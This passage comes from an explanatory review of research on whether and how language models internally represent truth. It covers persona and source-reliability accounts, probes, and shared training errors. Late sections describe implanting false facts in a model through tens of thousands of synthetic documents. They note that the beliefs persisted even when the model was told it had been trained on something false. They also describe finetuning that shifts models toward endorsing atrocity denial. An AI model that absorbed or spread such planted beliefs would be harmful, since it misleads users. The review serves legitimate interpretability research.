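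Even at face value, the effect is small. In the artificial language, the truth of the first half determines the truth of the second. In the corpus, if one event is labeled certain-false, the chance that another in the same document is too rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%. On average, one label removes about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty about another, out of a possible 0.15. A long document provides many labels, so the total could be larger, but the pressure each statement adds to represent truth would be far weaker than in the experiments.

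The hypothesis may still be right, since false claims cluster on conspiracy sites and true ones in careful reference books. But some text mixes the two, such as articles that debunk myths and put each falsehood next to its correction. To settle the matter, someone would need to fact-check many claims on each of a large sample of pages and measure how much one error on a page raises the chance of another.

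### The same bit under another name

Better corpus evidence wouldn't remove a deeper difficulty, which is that in the artificial language the "correct" attribute is only the frequent one. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the notion of truth that earlier studies found in language models as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data".

Suppose the coin T now marks acceptance instead of truth. Let g(x) be the attribute that some community accepts for x. When T is 1, the writer gives the accepted attribute both times, and when T is 0, the writer gives random ones. The derivation still holds, so knowing T still saves H₂(ρ). The training texts are the same strings as before, so the same training run produces the same matrix and direction. The result shows that prediction can lead a model to represent whether a statement agrees with the answer it has stored,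 but it gives no reason to call that agreement truth rather than acceptance.

For divergent statements, this mechanism implies that the "true" signal will follow the most frequent answer, and will follow the accepted answer only where the two are the same. This is because the model stores whichever attribute the training text made most likely. If most passages about how much of their brains people use give the figure as ten percent, the comparison will find a match, and the signal will be high for the myth. For the fact about dieting, the signal will be high only if most of the text on the subject gets it right.

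Unlike real models, this mechanism can't handle negation. It would match "Paris" with "France" in the sentence "Paris is not in France" and so treat the sentence as true. Marks and Tegmark looked at how the separation develops from layer to layer and suggested that early layers might represent something like a "close association" between city and country, which correlates with truth in ordinary statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Later layers seem to have a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both. The artificial model has only the equivalent of the early feature. The later feature is harder to explain by matching alone, but it could still represent whether people would accept the whole sentence, including the negation.

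### What truth predicts once acceptance is known

To get a reason for tracking truth in particular, we need text that truth helps to predict even when the model already knows what people accept. Information theory has a measure of this, conditional mutual information:

I(T; Y | A) = H(Y | A) − H(Y | A, T)

T is now whether a statement is true, A is whether people accept it, and Y is some later piece of text. H is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once we know the variables to the right of the bar. If the result is zero, knowing whether the statement is true doesn't help predict Y once we know whether people accept it, however closely truth and acceptance are correlated.

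In a made-up example, half of all claims are true, half are accepted, and truth and acceptance agree 90% of the time. Y is whether the next paragraph supports the claim. In forum posts, the next paragraph supports 90% of accepted claims and 10% of the others, whether or not they are true. In laboratory reports, it supports 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, whether or not people accept them.

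| Bits saved in predicting the next paragraph | Forum posts | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| By truth alone | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| By acceptance alone | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| By truth, once acceptance is known | 0 | 0.21 |
| By acceptance, once truth is known | 0.21 | 0 |

In laboratory reports, a model that uses only the fact that a claim is accepted should predict support with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. If it also uses whether the claim is true, 0.47 bits remain, and the difference is the 0.21 bits for truth.

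In the forum column, truth used alone saves 0.32 bits, but all of that saving comes through acceptance. A study that tested only whether truth helps prediction would find that it does, and could easily mislead us about why.

Real training text is a mixture. Suppose 5% of it were laboratory reports and the rest forum posts, and the model could tell which was which. Knowing whether a claim is true would then add about 0.01 bits on average to knowing whether it is accepted, and knowing whether it is accepted would add 0.20 bits to knowing whether it is true. Both gains are positive, so a model with spare capacity would do best to represent truth and acceptance separately. If the two agreed 99% of the time instead of 90%, the gain from truth in laboratory reports would shrink from 0.21 bits to 0.025. A model therefore gains less from telling truth and acceptance apart when the community that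 wrote the text is better at accepting only true claims.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model has the correct truth value for each claim. In practice it has to infer this from text. It can check a multiplication, or detect that someone born in 1950 can't have met a person who died in 1940, but it can't run the experiment that a laboratory report describes.

### When the signal appears in pretraining

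Researchers can check whether large models go through the same two phases by testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, factual statements after context that was either all true or all false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe score for true or false context |
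|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Memorisation rises quickly and then slows, while the extra uncertainty keeps growing, broadly as expected. But the phases overlap, with the probe score climbing while the model is still memorising, perhaps because new facts keep arriving. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. So the pressure they describe may exist in large models, but those models probably don't respond to it through the one-layer mechanism.

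Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested more recent checkpoints. Their false statements use an answer that is true of someone else, so a probe can't succeed just by spotting an odd answer. For example, they pair the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false one that he served in the Marine Corps. They measured error as 1 minus the probe score, so chance is 0.5. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the error fell from 0.29 after 10,000 steps to 0.15 at the end of the main stage of pretraining and 0.11 in the released base model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.18 after 15,000 steps to 0.10 at the end of the main stage and 0.07 in the released base model.

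Finetuning lowered these errors only slightly, to 0.096 and 0.062. When the probe had a million labelled statements, nearly all of that improvement appeared during training on example answers, before preference finetuning. This fits Du and colleagues' evidence that the truth direction comes mainly from prediction.

The falling errors are weaker evidence about when a signal for truth appears, because the curves reflect both learning facts and learning to represent truth. No probe can separate the two statements about Darnell if the model has never learned where Darnell served. A model that acquired a general truth signal early and then kept learning facts would produce the same falling error. To date the signal, Wu and Wei would have to test each checkpoint only on facts it can already complete.

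Probes can also make a model seem to learn a property earlier than it does. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model every 1,000 training steps. Probes began to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman" by step 1,000, and were about 95% accurate by step 4,000. But the two kinds of sentence contain different words, and that difference may be all a probe needs. Other pairs used milder words whose moral sense depends on the rest of the sentence, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. Probes first clearly beat chance on those pairs at around step 5,000.

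Moral approval is part of social acceptability, so very early in training a model already has some of what it would need to represent acceptability. We can't conclude that moral approval appears before truth, because the two sets of results come from different models. Fitting both kinds of probe on the same checkpoints would show which appears first.

I think the smooth improvement in OLMo-3 is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that the same family of models alternates between what is true and what sounds true. Wu and Wei's statements are ordinary biographical facts, for which the true answer is nearly always the usual one, so the probe error can fall steadily while the model's answers go back and forth on statements where the two differ. The alternation isn't just noise from the latest update, since one further training step left the answers almost unchanged. Wen and colleagues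 suggest that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallower ones that the model learned earlier, and that recent training data may determine which prevails. If they are right, pretraining can make a truth signal useful, and even produce one, but the released model may still answer according to what sounds true.

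## How models may separate truth by recognising who is speaking

True and false texts often look different, though Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism would work even if they looked alike. A public health agency and a conspiracy site differ in tone, spelling and layout as well as in their claims about vaccines, so a reader can often tell which one they are reading before reaching a factual claim. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that language models do something similar, and that this is why researchers can read truth from their activations.

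### Sources and clusters of sources

Joshi and colleagues call each source of text an agent. An agent has parameters θ_agent, which cover what it believes and how it writes. A persona is a cluster of similar agents, with parameters λ_persona. Text comes about in two steps:

θ_agent ~ p_agent(· | λ_persona)

x ~ p_text(· | θ_agent)

First, a source is drawn from a cluster, such as the BBC from a cluster of established news organisations. That source then produces a statement that fits its beliefs and style. No source is right about everything, so a model can form a general notion of truth only by connecting sources that are reliable on different subjects. To connect them, it needs a feature they share, such as formal writing or agreement with certain facts.

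The cluster is a latent variable, like the bias of a coin. A model that has read a context c can predict the next statement by weighting what each cluster would write by how likely that cluster is:

p(x | c) = Σ p(x | λ, c) · p(λ | c)

Recognising who is speaking can greatly reduce a model's loss. In the earlier example, 80% of the passages about brains give the figure as ten percent. Suppose that careful sources account for a fifth of the passages and give that figure only 4% of the time, while the rest give it 99% of the time. A model that can't tell the groups apart has an expected loss of 0.50, as before, while one that always recognises the group has an expected loss of 0.08.

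Recognising sources can help a model identify the true answer even when a false one is more common. Under simple matching, the "true" signal follows whichever answer is most frequent. A model that knows what careful sources write can store their less common answer alongside the popular one. If its "true" signal is high for whatever careful sources would write, it will be low for a popular myth. The signal still reflects what a particular group of writers would say. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in the field agree on, so their hypothesis is also about what experts endorse.

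### Predicting the answer from the question

To test whether a model infers the cluster from context, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods, such as the belief that blood type affects personality. They put the questions to Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, and had another model judge whether each answer was truthful. Then they fitted probes to Alpaca's activations on each question, before it began to answer.

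The best probe, at layer 17, predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.) The probes did no better than chance on the fixed instruction that preceded every question, and their scores rose as the model read more of the question. Probes on the finished answer did only slightly better.

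The effect is modest. The probes were right at most about 70% of the time, while always predicting "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time, because Alpaca answered only about 39% of a test sample truthfully. It is also unclear what the probes detected. Since Alpaca hasn't answered yet, Joshi and colleagues suggest that the activations reflect the question's style or its false presuppositions, such as the assumption that blood type reveals something about personality.

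Newer work suggests that such probes may instead measure whether the model knows the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted question-only probes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary trivia questions. The probes scored between 0.73 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting whether a model would name the right country for a city, but between 0.50 and 0.60 on school mathematics problems. When a model answered "I don't know", its activation usually lay at the low extreme of the probe's scale. One model's highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Darwin and Einstein.

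No group of writers promotes a false birth year for Darwin, so a probe given only the question can succeed even when there is no untruthful cluster to detect. Joshi and colleagues' result may therefore partly reflect confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test their trivia probe on TruthfulQA. Doing so would show how much of the original result can be explained by confidence.

### Finetuning on unrelated facts

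If a model has a general truthful persona, training it to give true answers on some subjects should make it more truthful on others. Joshi and colleagues finetuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, then tested it on the remaining 164, which concern unrelated facts, and on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BIG-bench. For comparison, they finetuned on two sets of ordinary questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO, to see whether practice at answering questions would help on its own.

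| Finetuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA, model as judge | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human judges | Truthful on BIG-bench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Practice alone didn't help. The gain also appeared on categories that the researchers had left out of the finetuning data, and a quarter of the training examples produced nearly all of the gain. We would expect this if finetuning mostly selects something the model already has, since so few examples could hardly teach it the answers to unrelated questions.

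However, finetuning may have selected something narrower than a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition and that "no" is often the right answer. Alpaca could have learned to write like someone who debunks myths, and that habit would carry over to every category in the benchmark. On the BIG-bench questions, the rise from 54% to 59% is well within the margin of error of about 11 points on each figure. The fall to 31% after training on false answers is too large for the margin of error to explain. But the false answers in TruthfulQA are mostly popular ones, so this model may have learned to repeat common beliefs.

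### Two schools of arithmetic

The second half of the hypothesis is that the persona forms only because reliable sources share features in the training data. Joshi and colleagues couldn't change Alpaca's pretraining data, so they trained small four-layer models on artificial equations. Each equation contains an agent, an operator, two numbers and a result. Every operator has a "true" and a "false" interpretation. For example, if one is addition and the other subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1.

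In one version of the data, two agents use the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others use it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each agent is reliable on a different set of operators, so none is reliable on all of them. The researchers fitted probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's next result would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the data contained agents that were reliable on every operator. Without such agents, the probes' scores varied widely between runs.

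A further experiment tested what the models predict for an agent on an operator they had not seen it use. Four agents appeared in training with only three of the four operators. When the training data contained a cluster of reliable agents, a model predicted true results on the fourth operator for the agent that had been reliable on the other three, and false results for the agent that had been unreliable. Without such a cluster, it predicted false results even for the reliable agent, apparently because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

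This is good evidence that models can learn clusters of sources and use them to fill gaps. It is weaker evidence about truth, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which interpretation of each operator to call true, so the model learned only that agents belong to two groups, each fairly consistent. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language has the same limitation.

### Both answers at once

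Joshi and colleagues also asked whether a model identifies the persona and then works out one answer, or works out both answers and then picks one. They fitted separate probes for the true and the false result at the equals sign, just before the model gave its answer, and tested them on the held-out operator.

| Agent | True result | False result |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable | 93% | 96% |
| Most reliable | 100% | 79% |
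| Control: result of an unrelated operation | 45–48% | 24–25% |

Both results were present whichever agent the equation named, so the model seems to compute both and then select one. Larger models show something similar. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that, on multiple-choice questions including TruthfulQA, one probe can often recover the correct answer from a model's activations while another recovers the different answer that the model goes on to give.

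A truth direction might represent whether the current speaker is reliable, or whether a statement is true regardless of who is speaking. The persona hypothesis directly explains the first kind of signal. The second also requires the model to store what reliable sources would write even while it imitates an unreliable one, as the arithmetic models do.

In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiments, the truth signal barely moved towards the beliefs of the historical figure being played, which fits this explanation. The researchers also fitted a direction that separates false claims the figure would have accepted from those the figure would have rejected, and it was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. So the model represents what the speaker would accept separately from the signal that truth probes find, although that signal could still follow what reliable modern sources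 would write.

Finetuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects too, did move the signal. False statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28 on the scale from false to true, while neutral falsehoods hardly moved. The training seems to have selected a persona defined more by its values than by its inaccuracy, because a generally untruthful persona should have raised neutral falsehoods as well.

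That result bears on the Persona Selection Model, a broader theory of chatbots. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the theory as extending ideas like Joshi and colleagues' to finetuned assistants. It explains an assistant's behaviour as the selection and refinement of one persona from the many that a model learns in pretraining. Such a persona can combine accuracy with manners, politics and many other traits.

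### Weighting sources by their record

A model could also use reliability while it is still learning facts, by absorbing more from sources that have agreed with other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with sources marked only by one of two random strings, or tags. They finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on "definitions" that each began with a tag and linked a made-up alias to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Separate training questions about the aliases agreed with the definitions that carried the first tag and contradicted those that carried the second.

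The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions about them. It later answered questions about the aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings, so the difference can only have come from how reliable each tag had been in earlier training.

A tag's good record could also outweigh the evidence about a particular claim. When the researchers made the tags only 95% dependable, the model absorbed definitions more when they had the reliable tag and the training questions contradicted them than when they had the unreliable tag and the questions supported them.

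These effects were small, and one result is puzzling. When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better if the alias's definition had carried a completely new tag than if it had carried the reliable one. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. In the standard setup, probes of the model's activations on a question couldn't identify which tag had come with the alias, so source reliability can shape what a model learns without producing anything like a truth direction.

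In real text, style can take the place of the tags. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on contradictory biographies of them in different styles. The finetuned model gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style one in 64% of comparisons, and it favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 60%. The model still favoured the newspaper version when the researchers worded the test sentences like a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles.

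Li and colleagues then added neutral text that supported one version or the other for some of the people, and tested the model on the rest. With equal support for both styles, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine neutral texts supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers, the preference reversed. This suggests that models favour formal text because it has tended to agree with other text, and can stop favouring it when that agreement is missing. The evidence comes from finetuning on invented facts, so it doesn't establish how the preference first arose in pretraining. The model also responded to agreement between texts, which the researchers could create for any claim.

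### Standing and the look of rigour

A source's standing affects which claims trained models favour, even when neither claim is true. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting, equally plausible facts about fictional people and places, with each fact attributed to a fictional source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

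Repetition could overturn this ranking. When the researchers printed the social media version twice under the same username, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, and their answers shifted by an average of 30 percentage points. Printing one copy under two usernames shifted the answers by only 6 points. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, so much of the models' apparent response to agreement is a response to repeated text.

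Another experiment tested whether models judge a source by how reliable it appears or by evidence they can check. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for an estimate. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a figure near 75%, that interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

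When the models reviewed that claim by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But in the conversation, the source still gained about 74% as much extra influence from impossible statistics as from valid ones. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in its written reasoning 29% of the time, and in about half of those cases it endorsed the source anyway.

Probes on two of the models support this. A probe for whether a source's methodology looked sound, fitted on one subject such as marketing, also worked on another such as public health, with average scores of 0.83 and 0.92. A probe for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance, although probes could read this information when the claim appeared alone. So while these models were combining sources, they had a signal for whether a source looked rigorous that held across subjects, but no such signal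 for whether its numbers could be right.

Jargon from the wrong field gave a source almost no extra influence, so the models were distinguishing suitable methods from unsuitable ones rather than just responding to technical language. That takes some knowledge of the subject, and suitable methods tend to produce better results.

These findings place source recognition in the top row of the two-by-two table, because prediction can produce it. They don't settle which column it belongs in. The reliable cluster could be held together by accuracy or by formality and standing, and Joshi and colleagues say that they don't know whether the features are spurious. The evidence suggests that models weigh sources in a prompt more by standing and apparent rigour than by accuracy. The truth direction for simple statements may have a different basis, because those statements usually name no source and share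 one plain style.

### A reliable source that writes badly

The two possibilities come apart for a source that is accurate but looks disreputable, such as a forum user who can't spell and gets the facts right. Suppose that half of all sources are reliable. Reliable sources write formally 80% of the time and make true claims 90% of the time, while for the others the figures are 20% and 30%. Suppose also that style and accuracy are independent within each group. A model that combined both cues correctly would estimate the chance that a source's next claim is true as follows:

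| Source | From style alone | After three checkable claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled forum post, all three claims true | 42% | 82% |
| Polished report, all three claims false | 78% | 31% |

A model that used only style would stay at the figures in the first column. Researchers could write such passages with the three claims on unrelated subjects, so that the model couldn't just continue a local pattern. They could then measure the model's answer to a new question and its truth signal for the source's next claim. They could also add a style marker to the arithmetic data and train models from scratch, varying how much style and accuracy overlap.

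Even if the forum user's claims came to score higher than the report's, the model might only be favouring sources that agree with its memorised answers, which could be the accepted ones. To rule that out, the test should use checkable claims that the model can work out for itself and that most people get wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The problem should use new numbers so that the model can't have memorised the answer. If a source's later claims score higher after it gives the correct but unpopular answer, the model is using accuracy to judge the source. If they score lower, it is using agreement with other people.

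## What happens when the training text is consistently wrong

Sources can agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. A model that favours whatever sources agree on will usually favour the truth, since people who make independent mistakes rarely make the same one. The difficult case is a falsehood that is as common as the truth and just as systematic. If prediction favours truth itself, the model should still favour the true answer somewhat in that case.

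### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 100 passages answer the question "What is 17 × 24?", and only half of them give the correct answer, 408. In one collection, the other 50 passages contain ten different slips, each of which occurs five times. In a second collection, the other 50 writers all learned the same faulty method and give 398. A model that has learned only these frequencies, and has no preference for truth, would behave as follows:

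| | Ten different errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 5% | 50% |
| Correct answer's share against one wrong answer | 91% | 50% |
| Correct answer's share against all wrong answers | 50% | 50% |

The correct answer is much more common than any one of the scattered errors, but no more common than the shared error. If only 10% of the passages gave the correct answer and the rest were split evenly among the ten scattered errors, each error would have 9%, so the correct answer would still be the most likely single answer.

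The third row also shows why it is a mistake to test whether a model favours the truth by comparing a correct answer with just one incorrect answer, as researchers often do. In the first collection, this model would pass every such test, even though it gives wrong answers exactly as much probability as they have in the text. The wrong answers split half of the probability between them, so each one is less probable than the correct answer.

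### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoids this mistake by adding up the probability of every possible error. The main experiments train small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, which cover arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solution contains a random error. In the other, a single false rule for each type of problem produces all the wrong solutions. The measure is:

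share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

The sum covers every wrong solution the error generator could have written for that problem, an average of 12 for random errors. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take. A higher score means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency explains.

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: correct beats one error | Consistent false rule: share | Consistent false rule: share, equal lengths only |
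|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models did favour correct solutions over random errors, with a share of 59.0%. The comparison with a single error gives 87.4%, which makes the excess over 50% look about four times as large. The smaller models showed no preference on the summed measure, although they already passed between 72% and 89% of the pairwise tests.

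Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favoured errors. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on a related set of problems without any errors, it still gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers. In a second set of data, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the preference for correct solutions was present from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million. It persisted even with four random errors for each correct solution. The 86-million-parameter model then gave the correct one a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

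No model favoured the truth over the consistent false rule. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. The share was 49.7% for a 418-million-parameter model with a more recent design, trained on more problems.

Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. Half the paragraphs in one training set came unchanged from Wikipedia, and the other half had their names swapped consistently, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models favoured the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of comparisons. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

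A model can favour a shared error that is only somewhat more common than the truth. When 60% of the mathematics solutions followed the false rule, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs.

### A withdrawn explanation

Krestnikov originally explained these results by compression. A model with a lower loss on a text can encode that text in fewer bits. Correct solutions follow a few rules, which a model can store once, but it would have to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule takes no more bits to store than the true one. This account implies that training should favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe.

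Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov added up all the errors. In the first, each wrong solution followed a rule picked at random from several false ones. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the correct solution went from winning 47% of pairwise tests to winning 79%, but with the errors summed, the share stayed at 48%.

The second experiment made a single false rule longer. Instead of a·b, the rule gave a·b + T[|a| mod L], where T is a table of L fixed numbers that the model has to learn. As L rose from 1 to 64, the correct solution's share against the one error in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the largest model, but its share against every error that the table could produce fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that longer false rules lose more to the truth, and now treats compression as the motivation for the study, not a mechanism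 that it measured.

The same experiment produced an exception to the main result. With L = 1, the false rule is perfectly consistent, but the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. This rule changes only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the later steps correct. Those steps may give the model extra evidence for ordinary arithmetic, but Krestnikov didn't test this, and it is still unclear which features of a false rule determine the outcome.

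### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed, at about 17 per problem, and varied how easily a model could predict which one would appear. In one version the choice was random. In others it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, on two or three such digits, or on all the numbers together. These are the shares in a 474-million-parameter model:

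| What determines the error in the training text | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (no model learned this) | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The truth had a small advantage over errors the model couldn't predict, but lost it when the errors followed a pattern the model could learn. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results for chance and for one digit.

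The correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the specific error in the training text. Its overall share fell below 50%, to 43.4%, because other possible errors also received some probability. The 43.4% therefore doesn't mean that the model had switched to the false answer. Krestnikov points out that the model may just have become less sure of the correct solution.

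These results fit the earlier argument that swapping the labels "true" and "accepted" leaves the training text, and therefore the trained model, unchanged. They also share its limitation, because nothing else in Krestnikov's data depends on which rule is right. For example, the data contains no account of someone running out of floor tiles after using the false rule to order them. The experiments therefore show what happens when two systems are equally common and orderly and no other text favours either, but they don't measure how far real text corrects a shared error. Adding a chain of checks to the solutions raised the correct solution's pairwise score against the consistent rule, but Krestnikov didn't measure the summed share for that version.

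### Popular myths in real text

The best-known evidence that models absorb shared errors from ordinary text comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which distinguishes two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that the model has not learned a task well enough. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, but the correct answer is 152,643. People don't commonly write that wrong answer, and a model that learned multiplication better would stop giving it. The second reason is that the training text makes the false answer likely. For example, many people write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model may repeat the claim. Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood. They predicted that larger models would produce more of these, because larger models learn the text better.

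On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the best model gave truthful answers 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on the trivia, so the form of the questions wasn't the main problem. But the 58% is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 repeated myths in general, because the researchers had discarded many questions that it consistently answered correctly.

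Size no longer has this effect in finished chat models. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) write in *Judging by the Cover* that current models are approaching the human score on a version of TruthfulQA with two answer choices.

The real improvement is probably smaller than the scores suggest. Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier that uses six simple features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, without access to the questions. It identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, mostly by using the negations, since the right response to a myth is often some form of "no". The questions have also been public since 2021, so models may have trained on them.

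The improvement also does not show that prediction came to favour truth, because developers finetune these models after pretraining. Wen and colleagues found that OLMo3 versions with only pretraining kept alternating between what is true and what sounds true, even after trillions of tokens. And TruthfulQA measures only what models write, not their internal signals.

### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can test internal signals more directly by creating the false text themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the fact was true. They then trained Llama on these documents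 mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

After this training, they fitted a truth probe to the model's activations on unrelated general knowledge, then applied it to pairs of statements, one giving the implanted falsehood and the other the original truth. For most of the facts, the probe usually classified both the falsehood as true and the truth as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square).

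The models also used the false claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They mostly stuck to these claims even when told that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. So a truth direction fitted on ordinary facts can classify a falsehood as true if enough documents repeat it, even when the model's earlier training contradicted it.

However, a persuasive prompt, without any training, also made the probe misclassify most of the facts. The prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, while the trained models usually didn't. This makes the probe readings harder to interpret, because the probe can react the same way to a claim the model will soon drop and to one it will defend.

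Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the original truth leaves any trace. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any direction that still separated true from false. They fitted each probe on all but one of the facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

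These probes may have partly detected properties that have little to do with truth. When the researchers broke one probe down into simpler features, some of those features responded to "normalness", such as how typical or culturally conservative a text was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have used that difference.

The inverted readings contrast with Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing experiments on the same 70-billion-parameter model, where finetuning on a historical figure's answers hardly changed the truth signal. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the model more thoroughly, first on a description of a character's worldview and then on self-descriptions written in character. This raised the scores of falsehoods the figure would have believed by 0.12 on the scale from false to true, compared with 0.05 for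 ordinary finetuning. It also lowered the scores of modern truths that people of the figure's time would have rejected.

The contrast may arise because a role-playing model learns what one character thinks, while Slocum and colleagues' documents look like many independent sources that agree. This difference should matter a great deal if models judge claims by who makes them, as the persona hypothesis proposes. But the experiments also used very different amounts of text, with only 300 example answers in the ordinary role-playing finetuning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by attributing all 40,000 documents about cakes to a single eccentric baker.

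Training a model on a falsehood can also change its decisions less than its answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. When asked about the false facts directly, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a game whose decisions depended on the same facts, they made choices based on the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on truthful documents. Later training on corrections restored the true answers but did not undo the change in decisions.

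### Models trained only on old text

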